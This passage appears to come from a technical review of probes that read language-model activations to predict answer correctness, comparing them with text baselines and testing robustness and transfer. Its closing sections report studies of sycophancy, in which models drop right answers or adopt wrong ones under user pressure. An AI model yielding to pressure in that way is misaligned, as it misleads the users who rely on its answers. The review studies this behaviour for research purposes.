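The self-judgement direction still tracked self-judgement in all eight transfers, while the correctness direction scored below chance in all eight. The plain contrast, which is an ordinary probe, ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones every time. Probes pick up self-judgement even when the labels leave it out, because models endorse their right answers more often than their wrong ones. In this sample, Llama-3.1-8B endorsed 33% of its right answers about films and 11% of its wrong ones, so subtracting the average for wrong answers from the average for right ones leaves some endorsement in the result.

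Lu checked several simpler explanations. The self-judgement direction stayed ahead in all eight transfers after Lu removed the effects of answer length and token confidence from the scores. It also stayed ahead in all eight when Lu fitted the directions to differences between two answers to the same question, which cancels anything the question itself contributes. Shuffled labels and random directions produced nothing comparable. The pattern also appeared on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. In all 16 of those tests, the self-judgement direction scored above 0.5 and the correctness direction scored below 0.5, although one of the gaps disappeared when Lu controlled for the answer letter.

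When Lu analysed all four cells together, comparing answers to the same question, the correctness direction's scores rose with correctness in every transfer, but they rose more with self-judgement. So a correctness AUROC of 0.3 on conflict cases doesn't mean that the direction generally favours wrong answers. The scores may rise more with self-judgement because yes or no is a coarse measure of opinion. If a model gives "yes" a higher probability for its endorsed right answers than for its endorsed wrong ones, subtracting C from A still leaves some opinion in the result. Lu's experiments don't test this.

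The sample is also narrow. Lu kept only questions that a model had answered both rightly and wrongly, and only pairs where the model gave at least 70% probability to one verdict on each answer. The results describe high-confidence disagreements and don't show how common these are in ordinary use. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. All of these directions are differences of averages, so a probe trained to tell B from C might do better. Within single subjects, the correctness direction worked in one case out of eight (Llama on maths, with an AUROC of 0.693), which hints at this possibility.

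### What the text alone can predict

A probe can also score well by using features visible in the text, which, unlike self-judgement, don't come from the model. Researchers who used probes to study grammar ran into this problem years earlier. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech from its activation. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe could do this by memorising that "walk" is a verb, so a high score did not necessarily show that the activation encoded grammar.

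Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, relabels the text to match, and trains the same kind of probe on the new labels. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well on them only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control, and another scores 95% and 70%, their selectivities are 7 and 25 points. The second probe is better evidence about the activations, despite its lower accuracy on the real task.

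Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, were slightly more accurate than probes on the second layer but much less selective. They also found that linear probes were more selective than probes that were small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is an argument for keeping probes simple.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them, which makes them poor imitations of real language tasks. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the activations, not only on the probe's capacity to memorise.

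For correctness probes, a more direct version of the check changes the input instead of the labels. One classifier gets the activations, another gets only the text, and both learn to predict the same grades. Only the first classifier's improvement over the second counts as the activations' contribution.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) makes this comparison with ConfabQA, a set of 784 factual questions. Similar question sets often combine easy older facts with events from after the model's training data ends, so a classifier can predict failure just from a mention of 2025. ConfabQA adds obscure older facts to break this link between date and failure. The first of its four baselines uses the words of the question. The second uses simple measurements such as length and any year mentioned, the third adds the topic to those measurements, and the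 fourth also adds a human's label for how well known the fact is.

The probe read Qwen3-1.7B's activations at the end of the prompt. Its accuracy looks very different depending on the comparison:

| Target | Always guess the commoner label | Best text baseline | Probe | Added by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 points |
| Correctness, older facts only | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 points |
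| Correctness, obscure older facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 points |

The correctness probe gains 12 to 32 points over guessing but at most 3 points over the best text baseline, which is less than its accuracy varied between test splits. The comparison is a little unfair in both directions. The probe's layer could be chosen from 29, while the strongest baseline on the full set used a human judgement that a working system wouldn't have. Without that judgement, the probe's lead on all questions would be 4.5 points.

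Written reasoning contains many more clues than a question does. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied long solutions to hard maths problems by two Qwen3 models. Their text baseline used eleven features, including how often the model checked its work or backtracked and where in the text the final answer appeared. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, while the hidden-state probe reached 0.81 for both. The improvement was statistically clear, but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that the activations added anything.

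They also tried to find the step at which a solution went wrong, which they defined by restarting the model from successive points in a failed solution and looking for the point after which it almost never reached the right answer. The median position of this step was 70% of the way through the solution for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. Because the step usually comes late, a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the solution's length is hard to beat. At 4B, a probe trained to find the step didn't beat this rule in any of 10 runs. An average of five probes did beat it under one of two training settings, so the activations may contain useful information that noisy labels obscured. The labels were based on only 4 to 16 restarts at each point.

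### Two answers to the same question

Question difficulty is the hardest clue to rule out, because no list of features captures all of it. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes it completely. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard one ten times and gets one right. A signal that scores every answer to the easy question 1 and every answer to the hard question 0 can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Across both questions, there are 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The signal orders 81 of them correctly, ties on 18 and gets 1 wrong. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.90 across both questions, but only 0.5 within either one.

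Kirin's early-reasoning probe, which easily beat token confidence, needed this check because the original baseline included nothing about difficulty. The probe was tested on synthetic logic puzzles with a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. On 1,164 new puzzles, Kirin added six facts about each question to the baseline, including its length, the depth of the proof it needed and which option was correct. The baseline then reached 0.681, about the same as the 0.683 from activations alone. Combining the two reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, but the 95% interval for that gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so it could be zero.

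The probe did better at comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. It gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline, so it can't have been detecting only the question's difficulty. But a simple classifier trained on the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens of reasoning scored 75%. Both seem to pick up on how quickly the model reaches an answer. In most pairs, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer came sooner and 52% otherwise. The result also may not generalise far. The within-question figure was 53% on grade-school maths problems and 57% on another version of the model, and neither is distinguishable from chance.

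Computer programs allow a stricter comparison, since a tiny edit can break one while barely changing how it looks. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, tested probes on diffusion language models, which repeatedly revise a partly masked text rather than writing from left to right. They made small changes to programs, such as replacing < with <=. A probe on the model DiffuCoder still separated programs that passed their tests from those that failed, with AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.77, so it was evidently detecting more than style.

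That didn't make the probe better than the model's own output probabilities. When the researchers compared DiffuCoder's attempts at the same problem, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842. Token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, had 0.838. With only 19 problems, the two are effectively tied. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a conventional left-to-right model tested on 56 problems, the probe had 0.677 and token confidence had 0.703. The probe did worse there even though the researchers had chosen its best layer using the same scores they reported, which tends to inflate a probe's score.

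Token probabilities come from the model rather than the text. A system that can read a model's activations can usually read its token probabilities too, with almost no extra computation, so a probe is useful only if it improves on them. The comparison is fairest when both signals get the same training. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, made such a comparison for a related target, whether an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of a laboratory, would lower a model's confidence in the right answer to a physics problem. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.760, well above the 0.651 of a classifier trained on the problem's words. A classifier trained on token entropy reached 0.727, and they judged it to be on a par with the probe after scoring both on the same resampled sets of problems.

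### Where activations add something

Some probes beat every baseline they were tested against. The largest margins come from Kazei, on the trivia datasets PopQA and TriviaQA. For Llama 3.2 3B, adding activations to the best text baseline raised accuracy by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gains were only 4.4 and 9.6. Llama declines many of these questions, but its gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points after Kazei removed the refusals, so detecting refusals explains only a small part of them. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, because the larger Qwen3-4B gained just 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama's developers trained it to decline questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and Kazei suspects that this training produced the stronger signal. This is only a guess, because the two model families differ in many other ways. The baselines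 also left out token confidence, so the probes' advantage over simpler methods may be smaller.

Activations are more consistently useful for predicting a refusal. On ConfabQA they added 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, but only 2.2 for Llama, which refused nearly every question it couldn't answer about recent events. Refusals should be easier to predict than errors because the activation at the end of the prompt determines the first word of the reply, and Qwen's refusals almost always open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The probe's direction matches the word "as". Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, and the activations may not represent it.

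Subhnil and colleagues had a more marginal success. They trained a classifier on a re-encoded form of the activations to separate two kinds of failure: problems the model couldn't solve from any starting point, and problems it could have solved until one step in its reasoning. The classifier beat the best baseline by 0.055 for the 8B model and 0.049 for the 4B model. Only the 8B result clears their threshold of 0.05, but the uncertainty in these figures is much larger than the gap between them, so the two results are effectively the same.

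The most demanding baseline is a probe trained on another language model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model given the same question. The second model's activations can capture topic, wording and difficulty in far more detail than a hand-made list of features. On full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage.

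This could mean that the activations contain nothing private, or it could happen because models tend to get the same questions right. Models of similar size both succeed or both fail on about 80% of factual questions, so if Gemma's activations reveal whether Gemma will be right, they also predict fairly well whether Llama will be. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored their existing probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's activations did, in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets.

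The advantage was small. In a follow-up that added a 32B model, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA, averaged over layers. It was close to zero in early layers and grew with depth, which would make sense if later activations reflect whether the model has recalled a particular fact, since another model can't supply that information. On maths problems there was no advantage even where the models disagreed, perhaps because difficulty depends mostly on the problem itself. A gate for maths answers could have worked just as well using activations from a different model of similar size.

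## Rewording, unfamiliar text and new subjects

A gate's inputs change even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Users make typos, write in other languages and ask about subjects missing from the probe's training data. If a frozen probe's AUROC falls after such a change, refitting the probe can show whether another direction still separates true from false. More labelled examples can correct the probe only if such a direction exists.

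In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found both failures in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using linear probes trained to classify statements as true or false. A probe trained on statements that count cities in a list of two ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82, so the model's activations held much of the information. Retraining helped much less with equations that had three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. When the prompt asked whether the equation was correct, even a probe trained on these equations had an AUROC of 0.59. A non-linear probe, or one that read an earlier token, might have done better.

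### Typos, odd word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked for loss of separability on a much larger scale, using over 2,000 probes on ten open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used Azaria and Mitchell's simple true and false sentences, along with exam-style questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. They joined each exam-style question to one of its candidate answers and labelled the pair right or wrong.

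Haller and colleagues then altered the text. Some versions had one to five typos, and others had stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters. They also used software to negate the sentences, reorder their clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translate them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a lower score couldn't come from reusing a probe trained on the original text. But they kept the layer that worked best on the original text, so they may have missed information that had moved to another layer.

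To measure how unfamiliar a text is to a model, they used its perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

Here $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. Perplexity is the inverse of the average per-token probability used for token confidence, so an average of 0.71 gives a perplexity of 1/0.71, or about 1.4. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity. The researchers checked this measure on an OLMo model, whose training data is public. Higher-perplexity versions of the simple sentences tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in that data, with a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and frequency.

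For each model and dataset, they plotted AUROC against average perplexity and fitted a line. A steeper downward slope means that AUROC falls faster as the text becomes less familiar. On the simple sentences, Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or above with a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True). The slope was about −0.45 for both activation probes and −0.64 for P(True), so asking the model was the more fragile method here. These are the slopes for the neural-network probe on several models:

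| Model | Simple sentences | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

MMLU has the steepest slope for all the Llama and OLMo 2 models in the table. The Gemma slopes on MMLU are positive but no larger than their standard errors, so they could easily be zero.

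Each slope in the table divides a model's fall in AUROC by the rise in that same model's perplexity, so the slopes are not a sound basis for ranking models. If typos barely raise a model's perplexity, a modest fall in AUROC produces a steep slope. This may partly explain why the 70B model looks so fragile.

A probe that starts near chance also has little room to get worse. Haller and colleagues left the 1B Llama out of their comparison of model sizes because its probe started at 0.59. The same problem affects their comparison of MMLU subjects. Virology looks the most robust, with a slope of −0.05, but its probe also started at 0.59. High-school world history started at 0.83 and had a slope of −2.04. Marketing is a fairer comparison for history. It started higher, at 0.91, but had a slope of only −0.79. The history questions are almost nine times as long, which may contribute to the steeper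 slope.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain all of the damage. Translation lowered the 8B model's AUROC on the simple sentences without measurably raising perplexity. MMLU subjects with more familiar wording weren't reliably more robust either. Negation had no effect on the activation probes, though it noticeably lowered the AUROC of P(True).

### Lost knowledge or a broken signal

Haller and colleagues conclude that models have shallow knowledge, tied to the wording they saw in training, and call their result a "fundamental challenge for the utility of truthfulness probes". The first conclusion could be right without the second, because if a model can't make sense of a garbled sentence, a signal that stops separating true from false accurately reflects that the model no longer knows whether the sentence is true.

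Suppose a model understands a share $k$ of the statements. A probe scores those 1 if they are true and 0 if they are false, and gives everything else 0.5. The only true–false pairs it can't put in order are those where the model understands neither statement. These are ties, which count as half, so

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k)^2$$

If typos reduce $k$ from 0.9 to 0.4, the AUROC falls from 0.995 to 0.82. But a gate that ignores every score of 0.5 still makes no mistakes, and its coverage correctly falls from 90% to 40%.

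To test whether the decline reflects missing knowledge, Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The probes started higher on these questions but declined at least as fast. The neural-network probe had a slope of −0.67, compared with −0.53 on the full set, and P(True) had a slope of −0.67, compared with −0.59. So the decline isn't confined to questions that were too hard for the model from the start.

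But the researchers chose this subset using the unaltered questions, so the model may not have been able to answer them once typos were added. Some of the correct answers were also lucky guesses, because MMLU questions have four options. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/4$. The 8B model got 68% of anatomy questions right, so $k = 0.57$ and about 16% of its correct answers were guesses. In "global facts", where it got 42% right, about 46% of its correct answers were guesses.

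A decisive test would ask the model the altered questions and grade its new answers. If the model still answers a misspelt question correctly but a probe can't tell the right answer from a wrong one, the signal has failed. If the model now gets the question wrong, its knowledge has failed too, and a low confidence score would be correct. The distinction matters for gates, which need to predict whether the model's answer is right. A typo can change whether the answer is right without changing whether a statement is true, which is the label these probes learned.

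### Statements about things that don't exist

The probe in the example above gives a score of 0.5 whenever the model knows nothing. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested whether real probes do the same. They wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, then added a third class with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No model can have learned whether this is true, so they labelled such statements "neither". They tested 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

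Most truth probes learn from true and false statements only. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used conformal prediction to let three such probes abstain. This method uses labelled examples to turn a probe's score into a set of plausible labels that contains the right label at a guaranteed rate. They counted the verdict as "neither" if the set was empty or held both "true" and "false". The probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false.

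An extreme score from a two-way probe is therefore weak evidence that the model knows anything about the subject. This undermines the reassuring reading of Haller and colleagues' results. If garbled text does leave a model without knowledge, its probe may still give a confident score, and a gate using that score would release answers it should withhold.

Probes trained on all three classes did much better. The researchers' own method, sAwMIL, performed best and also transferred best between the three subjects. It looks at every token of a statement and learns which ones are informative. Its success doesn't prove that models represent ignorance, though, because the invented names are strange strings of letters and the probe may just detect unfamiliar words. It might also miss a real town that the model has never learned about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements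 need checking against more natural examples.

They also argue that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposites. They trained one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others, and the probes' directions weren't exact opposites. This may partly result from how they defined the probes. If the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average "neither" at (0, 1.73), the direction from the average of the other two to "true" is (1.5, −0.87), and the corresponding direction to "false" is (−1.5, −0.87). Their cosine is −0.5 rather than −1, even though true and false lie on opposite sides of the origin. The finding is good evidence that "neither" lies off the line between true and false, but weaker evidence about how true and false relate to each other.

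### Negation and other rewording

Negation is a useful test because it changes a sentence very little but reverses its truth. Most of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes scored below chance on negated sentences. Haller and colleagues found that negation did not worsen their probes' performance, but they had refitted the probes. These results suggest that true and false negated sentences remain separable, but not along the direction a probe learns from affirmative ones.

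Poulis and colleagues explain how a probe can end up reversed. They build on a 2024 proposal by Bürger and colleagues that activations contain two truth-related directions. One follows truth in every sentence, while the other follows truth in affirmative sentences and its opposite in negated ones. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. In a simplified version, the activation has two relevant numbers, $a\tau$ and $b\tau p$. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative sentences gives them weights in the ratio $a$ to $b$, so its score is proportional to

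$$a \cdot a\tau + b \cdot b\tau p = \tau(a^2 + b^2p)$$

For affirmative sentences this is $\tau(a^2 + b^2)$, which always has the right sign. For negated ones it is $\tau(a^2 - b^2)$, which has the wrong sign whenever $b$ is larger than $a$.

The relative strength of the two directions changes with depth. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direction that flips under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction explained more. Consistent with this, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences between layers 4 and 10, but worked well on both affirmative and negated sentences in the middle layers.

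In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute probes' failures on negated sentences to the language model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The kind of probe made little difference in the more capable models. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, even if it was barely better than chance. They also probed the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly balanced. Using a later layer might have prevented some of the failures.

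Bao and colleagues' probes, trained only on single facts, also worked on sentences joined by "and" or "or", again counting any score above 0.5 as success. For three of the topics, "or" was harder than "and".

Results are mixed on paraphrased questions, which keep the original meaning. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty direction in five models trained on wrong answers. The direction's AUROC was nearly perfect on TruthfulQA questions with their original wording. It fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were reworded by using synonyms, changing the sentence structure or translating them into another language and back. The direction was not refitted to the reworded questions, so this doesn't show whether a refitted probe would have recovered the distinction.

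In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a correctness probe lost 7.2% of its performance on reworded answers to new questions. The rewording only added a phrase such as "To be precise" or "Simply put" before the same answer, which is a much easier test than changing the sentence structure. Because the questions were also new, the rewording may not have caused all of the loss.

Adding even a neutral instruction to a prompt can make an existing probe less accurate. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and compared the directions of probes trained with and without it. For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Without retraining, the old probes lost a lot of accuracy in some layers, although probes trained with differently worded instructions had similar directions to one another. A developer who adds an instruction to a prompt should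 therefore test the existing probe again, even if the questions stay the same.

### From one subject to another

Confidence signals that predict whether the model's own answer will be right have a similar problem when the subject changes. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their pre-answer probe on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. For comparison, they used another company's model to turn each question's text into a numerical summary, then trained a classifier on those summaries, without the answering model's activations. The ranges below cover six models.

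| Test questions | Probe AUROC | Text classifier AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same dataset) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, but on new factual subjects the probe usually did better, often by a wide margin. A test on familiar questions can therefore understate what activations contribute, because text clues that work in one dataset may be useless in another.

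The probe worked well on simple arithmetic questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" but failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems that need several steps of reasoning. Probes fitted to GSM8K classified about 65–67% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for probes fitted to TriviaQA, so the activations did contain some information about success. The comparison doesn't show whether the refitted probes detected the model's competence or just the difficulty of the problem.

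Probes trained on one set of maths problems can work on another. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used a small neural network to decide when a model should abandon an attempt. A version trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, as a version trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was slightly weaker but still beat every baseline, even with the threshold chosen on the original dataset. These probes read activations during the model's reasoning, so they had information that isn't available before the answer begins. The failure to transfer from trivia to GSM8K could therefore come from reading activations too early as well as from the change of subject.

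Probes don't always transfer well, even from one set of factual questions to another. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), non-linear probes trained on TriviaQA had AUROCs of 0.68–0.74 on HaluEval, a test for invented content, and 0.57–0.68 on PopQA. Most did better than standard probes, but some were barely useful. Kazei moved probes between three question sets and compared their accuracy with that of always guessing the more common label. With Llama, the probes' average lead over this baseline fell only from 18.9 to 15.2 points after transfer. With Gemma and Qwen, the transferred probes did worse than the baseline. Kazei measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a shift in the probes' scores could explain some of these failures.

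Bao and colleagues changed the task as well as the subject. They trained probes on simple statements, then tested them on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions. On MMLU, these frozen probes usually had higher AUROCs than probes refitted on MMLU, which is an unusual result. Llama-3.1-8B may lack the knowledge to answer many MMLU questions, which would make the MMLU labels a noisy measure of what its activations represent.

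They also used a probe to decide which TriviaQA answers to release. Of all the answers they sampled, 55.3% were right. The probe released 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of those were right, which works out to about 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. The probe improved accuracy despite being trained without any questions, but a system built on it would still show users many errors.

### General and local directions

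A model may have several truth directions, some of which work widely and some in only one domain, which would explain both the successes and the failures. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the prompt asked for a dishonest persona, so the user expected false statements.

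A single probe trained on all the domains worked well on each of them, including both kinds of lying. A general direction therefore existed, but training on one domain didn't find it. Poor transfer between two datasets doesn't prove that the model lacks a common representation of truth.

Ying and colleagues then looked for both general and domain-specific directions. To find the general ones, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on a test of lying about insider trading. After removing the general directions, they still found others that worked well in one domain but near chance elsewhere. These may represent domain-specific kinds of truth, or they may reflect quirks of each dataset, since a language model wrote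 most of the statements.

They also found a measure that almost perfectly predicts how well a probe transfers. For probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations in the test domain, it is

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose two probes have directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the first coordinate of the activations has variance 100 while the second has variance 1. Both probes depend almost entirely on the first coordinate, so they rank examples in nearly the same way. The measure gives them a similarity of (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, whereas their ordinary cosine is 0. Across pairs of datasets, the measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer performance, against 56% for the ordinary cosine.

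The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the result less surprising. If one probe works in the new domain, another whose scores closely match will work there too. The measure explains why directions that look unrelated can still transfer, but a developer can't use it to avoid collecting labels, because one of the two probes needs labelled examples from the new domain.

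These directions seem to be arranged similarly in different models. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found a separate truth direction for each category of facts in 14 small models and compared how the directions were arranged. The arrangements were similar to some extent in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.80 after correction for measurement noise. The pattern was absent from the models' input layer, so it can't come only from the words in the statements.

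Further training can still change how a model represents truth. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of their kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, and tested them on answers that a model had changed to agree with the user. The AUROC was 0.74 in the 70B model before chat training and 0.62 in the chat version, even though the researchers had refitted the probes to the chat version's activations.

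## Misleading prompts, user pressure and jailbreaks

Some inputs push a model towards a particular answer, whereas typos and new subjects only make a question harder. A question can contain a false assumption, a user can insist on a wrong answer, and a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) can draw out an answer the model would normally refuse to give.

Suppose a model names Canberra as Australia's capital, then switches to Sydney because the user insists. A signal that tracks truth should drop, since the answer it scores is now wrong. If it stays high, it is tracking whatever answer the model currently gives. The pressure might also change the activations so much that the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

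### A falsehood taken for granted

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva-7B, an open model trained on Italian and English text, with prompts that contradicted each of 25 facts in five ways. Minerva got 29 of the 125 prompts wrong, and most of the errors came from a single framing.

| How the prompt presents the falsehood | Errors (of 25) | Errors with the true word still readable |
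|---|---|---|
| Presupposes it | 18 | 18 |
| Says that everyone agrees on it | 4 | 2 |
| Cites an invented source | 3 | 1 |
| States it as a premise | 3 | 3 |
| Asks a leading question | 1 | 1 |

The paper's example of a presupposition is "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The model usually corrected a falsehood when the prompt asserted it and then asked for the truth, but left it uncorrected when the question was about something else. The paper describes the final question as identical in all five framings, but this example doesn't fit that description. The large gap may therefore come from the presupposition, the change of topic, or both.

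Davide and Collovà tested whether the truth was still present inside the model using a Jacobian lens, which converts a mid-layer activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They counted the truth as readable if the true word ranked in the top ten, which it did in 25 of the 29 errors. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because a high rank may just mean that the word is related to the question. The true word came first in only 5 cases, and for a question about the Mona Lisa, the lens also ranked other painters' names highly.

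They also trained a linear probe on 640 prompts about other facts to tell true premises from false ones. The probe was 77% accurate at its best layer. On the main test, it flagged 18 of the 29 errors, along with 4 of 20 prompts whose premises were true. So a signal about the facts remained despite the misleading wording, but a gate built on it would have missed more than a third of the errors.

Davide and Collovà then tried ablation, which means removing a direction from the activations while the model writes. Removing the false word's direction corrected 11 of the 25 answers in which the true word was readable. Removing a random direction or the probe's direction corrected none. They conclude that the probe reads something the model doesn't use to produce its answer. But they removed the probe's direction only in later layers, where the probe's accuracy was about 61%, and not at layer 10,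 where it worked best. The 11 corrections are also ambiguous, because removing a word's direction may just stop the model from writing that word. When they removed the directions of true words, those words disappeared from 99 of 116 correct answers.

### When the user pushes back

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief, and researchers often explain it as approval-seeking. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that much of it is ordinary updating on new information. The researchers added a claim to multiple-choice questions and varied its stated source. Four frontier models followed false claims from users, but followed the same claims more often when an expert or a reference work appeared to back them. Telling the models that the user would never see the answer made little difference.

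In a mixed test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from credible sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. The model that resisted users best was also the least willing to accept a good correction. A confidence signal could have the same problem. If it never changed in response to users' suggestions, it would withstand pressure but fail to reflect useful evidence, so a fair test needs correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

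Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, ran such a test on short factual questions. The main experiment gave Qwen2.5-7B 200 questions from TriviaQA, of which it answered 119 correctly. Tran then sent different second messages in otherwise identical conversations:

| User's second message | Wrong answers put right (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
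| Says the answer is wrong, offers no other | 12 | 71 |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers a wrong one | 0 | 30 |
| Only states a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers the right one | 65 | 15 |
| Only states the right answer | 57 | 10 |

What mattered was whether the message named an answer. Criticism alone made the model drop 71 right answers and fix only 12 wrong ones. (Most of the right answers apparently lost after the user gave the right one are grading errors.)

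Tran measured four confidence signals on these conversations. One was a logistic-regression probe, fitted to the model's first answers and then frozen. The table gives each signal's AUROC before and after the user rejected the model's answer and suggested a wrong one. The probe's figures are for questions it was not trained on.

| Signal | First answer | After the wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
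| Frozen probe | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Token confidence | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 |

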